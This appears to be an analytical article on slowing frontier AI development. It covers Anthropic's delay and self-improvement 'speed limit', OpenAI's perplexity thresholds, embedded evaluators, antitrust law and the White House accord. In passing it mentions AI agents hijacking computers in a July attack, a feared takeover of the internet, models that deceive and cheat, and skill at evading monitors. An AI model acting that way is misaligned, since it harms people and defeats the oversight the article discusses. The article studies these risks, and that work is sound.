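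| 22 November | OpenAI publishes its record of how well its models predict text and suggests limits based on it | Figures published; limits proposed |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next training run and adopts a 14-day wait before new models may help build later ones | Delay under way; wait adopted as a trial |
| 30 November | Amodei outlines a federal law, and OpenAI's leaders propose limits that move as safeguards improve | Proposed |
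| 30 November | Britain proposes an international compact on human control of AI | Proposed |
| 4 December | Anthropic publishes figures like OpenAI's | Done |

### Why slow down now?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared, without claiming to have calculated the risk, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and no better behaved group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

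An earlier call for a joint pause came in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it the same month he incorporated a new AI company, and no leading developer stopped. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

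That is a fair answer to what anyone would do with the time, but it also means waiting until restraint is difficult, as in the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic, for example, was a young private company in 2023 and sold shares to the public in November 2026.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. The plan would not halt all training, which Amodei still considers neither feasible nor desirable.

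### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia took part in the meeting. The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and outside audits, and board supervision. Amodei writes that the accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

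The super intelligence accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and signatories face no penalty for breaking it. webindia123 calls it "morally binding" (*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). The companies' own staff, auditors and directors are responsible for checking compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The reported terms do not require any company to delay a model.

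A public promise can still have legal consequences. California is suing OpenAI partly for allegedly misleading people about its safety practices, and a signatory that skipped its audits might face a similar claim. The White House has also considered giving the accord legal force. AI companies made an earlier joint promise in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and could rewrite them.

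### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could make the rest of Amodei's plan believable, because they could tell rivals whether a company keeps its commitments. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly what was removed but must trust METR's interpretation of it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible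 interpretations.

Access also does not give evaluators authority over a company. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses before the bank failed in 2023 but had not made it fix them in time, even though they had legal powers over it. Evaluators who work at an AI company by invitation can report what they find, but the company can still decide to go ahead.

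### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed a federal law based on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier as a whole

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. This requirement would cover models that never go on sale, such as the research model behind most of the July attack. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, so that states could go further in most areas. Amodei also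 wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but Anthropic adopted only 14. He calls the shorter wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

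If a company needs D days to build a new model once the previous one can help, and must first wait W days, it can complete 365 / (D + W) generations a year.

| Generations a year | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days to build a model | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 days to build a model | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

If a company takes 100 days to build each model, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations by only about 12%. If AI help cut the building time to ten days, the same wait would reduce it by more than half. However fast the building became, a company could not exceed 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or about four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's version would therefore slow progress only slightly at the present pace, but much more if progress accelerated sharply.

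The arithmetic overstates the rule's effect because older models can keep working on the next generation during the wait, and because a single generation might bring a larger jump than before. Anthropic's wait also applies only to models that "advance the frontier", and the company has to decide which ones do.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested a different way to slow development: requiring a company to release a model to the public before using it in its own AI research. Outsiders would then know what the company had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that the incentives would be too perverse, because a company eager to use a new model in its research would have a reason to rush its release.

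### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic postponed the start of its next training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and make it better behaved. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. The pause has delayed some launches.

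Constantin reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others, including several of the most senior, were following them. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Moving staff may matter more than the dates, since a company that only postponed a training run could spend the six weeks preparing a better one.

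Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, but by 18 November it had listed its new GPT-6.2 models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote on 30 November that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

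In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue both for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits would move over time, and a developer could pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards were good enough.

Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had described a way to set the thresholds. Companies would agree on a level of AI ability, measured before the later stages of training, and would not cross it until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. In December he put the case more bluntly, telling an interviewer, "We must establish a stopping point." He fears an arms race that produces systems smarter than people and beyond their control, and thinks companies should not train systems they cannot control.

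Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, commented under the same title that OpenAI's plan was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point if each company judges its own safeguards, because a company that wants to continue will be inclined to find the evidence sufficient. But a limit that moves can still constrain companies if an outsider decides when it moves. A drug company, for example, cannot start the next stage of trials merely because it is confident, since a regulator reviews the evidence and can refuse. Neither of OpenAI's two essays names an outside verifier.

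### What perplexity measures

Pachocki's measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

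In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other methods mainly put this intelligence to use. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and that model.

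Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a burst of advances in this early stage of training could come as soon as 2027. Nobody knows which abilities will appear in that range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said that no one had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's scale. A limit at 0.70 might so be needlessly cautious or already too late.

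### Why companies cannot compare their scores

A perplexity score depends on how a company divides its text into tokens. In the example above, the first model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64. Another company's model might give the passage the same probability but divide it into six tokens instead of three. Its loss per token would be half as large and its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though it predicted the passage equally well.

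OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. OpenAI also admits that its test uses little text.

The choice of text also affects the loss, since repetitive code is easier to predict than original prose. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. An evaluator could solve much of this problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text and dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The text would have to be kept out of all training data, because a model that had already seen it would score too well.

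A common test would not stop a company from doing badly on purpose. Developers usually want to look capable, but a limit would give them a reason to look weak. Kaplan warns that a company can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. It could do this by changing how it arranges training or formats the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

### What a limit on loss would miss

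Perplexity does not measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better.

| Model | Loss before later training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below a loss of 0.90, GPT-4.5 would have broken the agreement and o3 would have complied, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

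Kaplan's more serious objection is that companies under such a limit would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The July attack somewhat supports this worry, since OpenAI had trained the research model involved to be persistent. Mowshowitz agrees about the danger but thinks Kaplan takes Anthropic's measures of good behaviour too literally.

Kaplan would still use perplexity, which he calls far better than total training compute, the measure in American and European law. He would combine it with measures of general ability, skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research, and have embedded evaluators check them. A company would find it harder to manipulate several measures at once. But someone would have to decide what happens when the measures disagree, and who that is would matter more if the decision required more judgement.

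Anthropic had already published related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees the actions of AI agents and how it divides its computing power among uses. Regulators could set a limit based on this division of computing power. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest capping the computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable, while leaving it free to use the rest for safety research and for customers.

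Such a cap would cover reinforcement learning as well as earlier training. Its weak point is that a company could relabel capability research as other work. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. If companies still found ways around the definition, the fallback would be to count everything they do, which is hard to evade but would also slow safety research.

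### Does competition law allow it?

Competition law probably limits private agreements to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals that agree to sell less or to hold back better products usually break it. Concern for safety is a poor defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

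European law is more permissive toward agreements whose benefits reach consumers. In 1999 the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology.

Under American antitrust law, an AI company can pause by itself, publish its test results and join its rivals in lobbying for a law. Agreeing on a common way to measure models is also likely to be safe. An agreement among the largest developers not to train models below a certain loss would be much riskier, because it resembles an agreement to limit output. American customers who proved that it had harmed them could claim triple damages. No court has ruled on such an agreement between AI developers, so their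 lawyers could only guess at the outcome.

A government can remove most of the antitrust risk by making a limit on the pace of AI development mandatory, since companies that obey it are not conspiring. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. American officials used the act this way in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic.

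### Britain and China

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the compact could apply to developers outside the White House accord. But if its terms are broad enough for both countries to sign, they might require little of either.

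The United States and China made a small start in September, when the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline could have helped in July if the agents had attacked a Chinese company, but it would not slow AI development. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their nuclear missiles until 1972.

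Amodei wants cooperation with China while the United States keeps its export controls on chips. The Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions, but a country could escape them by joining. The chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead, and China cannot end them by agreeing to slow down. They are therefore useful for holding China back but give it little reason to cooperate.

### Would the leaders entrench themselves?

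Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could say this describes a cartel. Companies that agreed not to build better models could keep selling their current ones while saving much of the cost of the next generation. Audits and evaluators would also take a larger share of newcomers' revenue. If they cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $100 million.

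Whether a limit protects the leading companies depends on its design. A ceiling on capability should shrink their lead, because it holds back the companies closest to it while others catch up, but a rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect that lead. Lawmakers could exempt small developers from some requirements, as California does with its fuller duties, and pay for the evaluators from public funds. They should be wary of any limit that the leading companies helped to draft and that lies just above the capabilities of those companies' best models.

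### The companies that have not agreed

Google and Meta signed the White House accord, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large gain in the ability of its Gemini models, according to Constantin. No Chinese developer is part of any of these plans. In the race model described earlier, a developer's lead limits how much it can do for safety, so a careful company that delays in a close race may lose the lead to a careless one.

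Amodei has two replies. The first is that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and can hold China back by other means, such as controls on chips. This does not address competition from other American companies, such as Google and Meta. The second is what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice.

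Outsiders cannot check that account, but something similar happened in public with perplexity figures. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November, even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to follow, and Anthropic did so on 4 December. This is encouraging only as a first step, because sharing data is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

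### Is it enough?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but thinks the strategy behind it falls well short of what the danger requires. In his view, Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead a race to the top, which draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is not worth it if even the best safety practices are badly inadequate. He also objects that Amodei asserts with little argument that careful work can make the risks very small.

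Amodei's case depends on that assumption. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not say what evidence of danger would trigger this, so the commitment is weaker than the promise Anthropic withdrew in February. Anyone who shares Mowshowitz's view of the danger would consider a 14-day wait and a six-week delay far too short.

The advantage of small steps is that a company that delays by six weeks risks little and can see whether its rivals respond before it risks more. A company that stopped for a year would be relying heavily on their goodwill. But small steps only help if larger ones follow. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January, though Anthropic itself will decide whether they are satisfactory.
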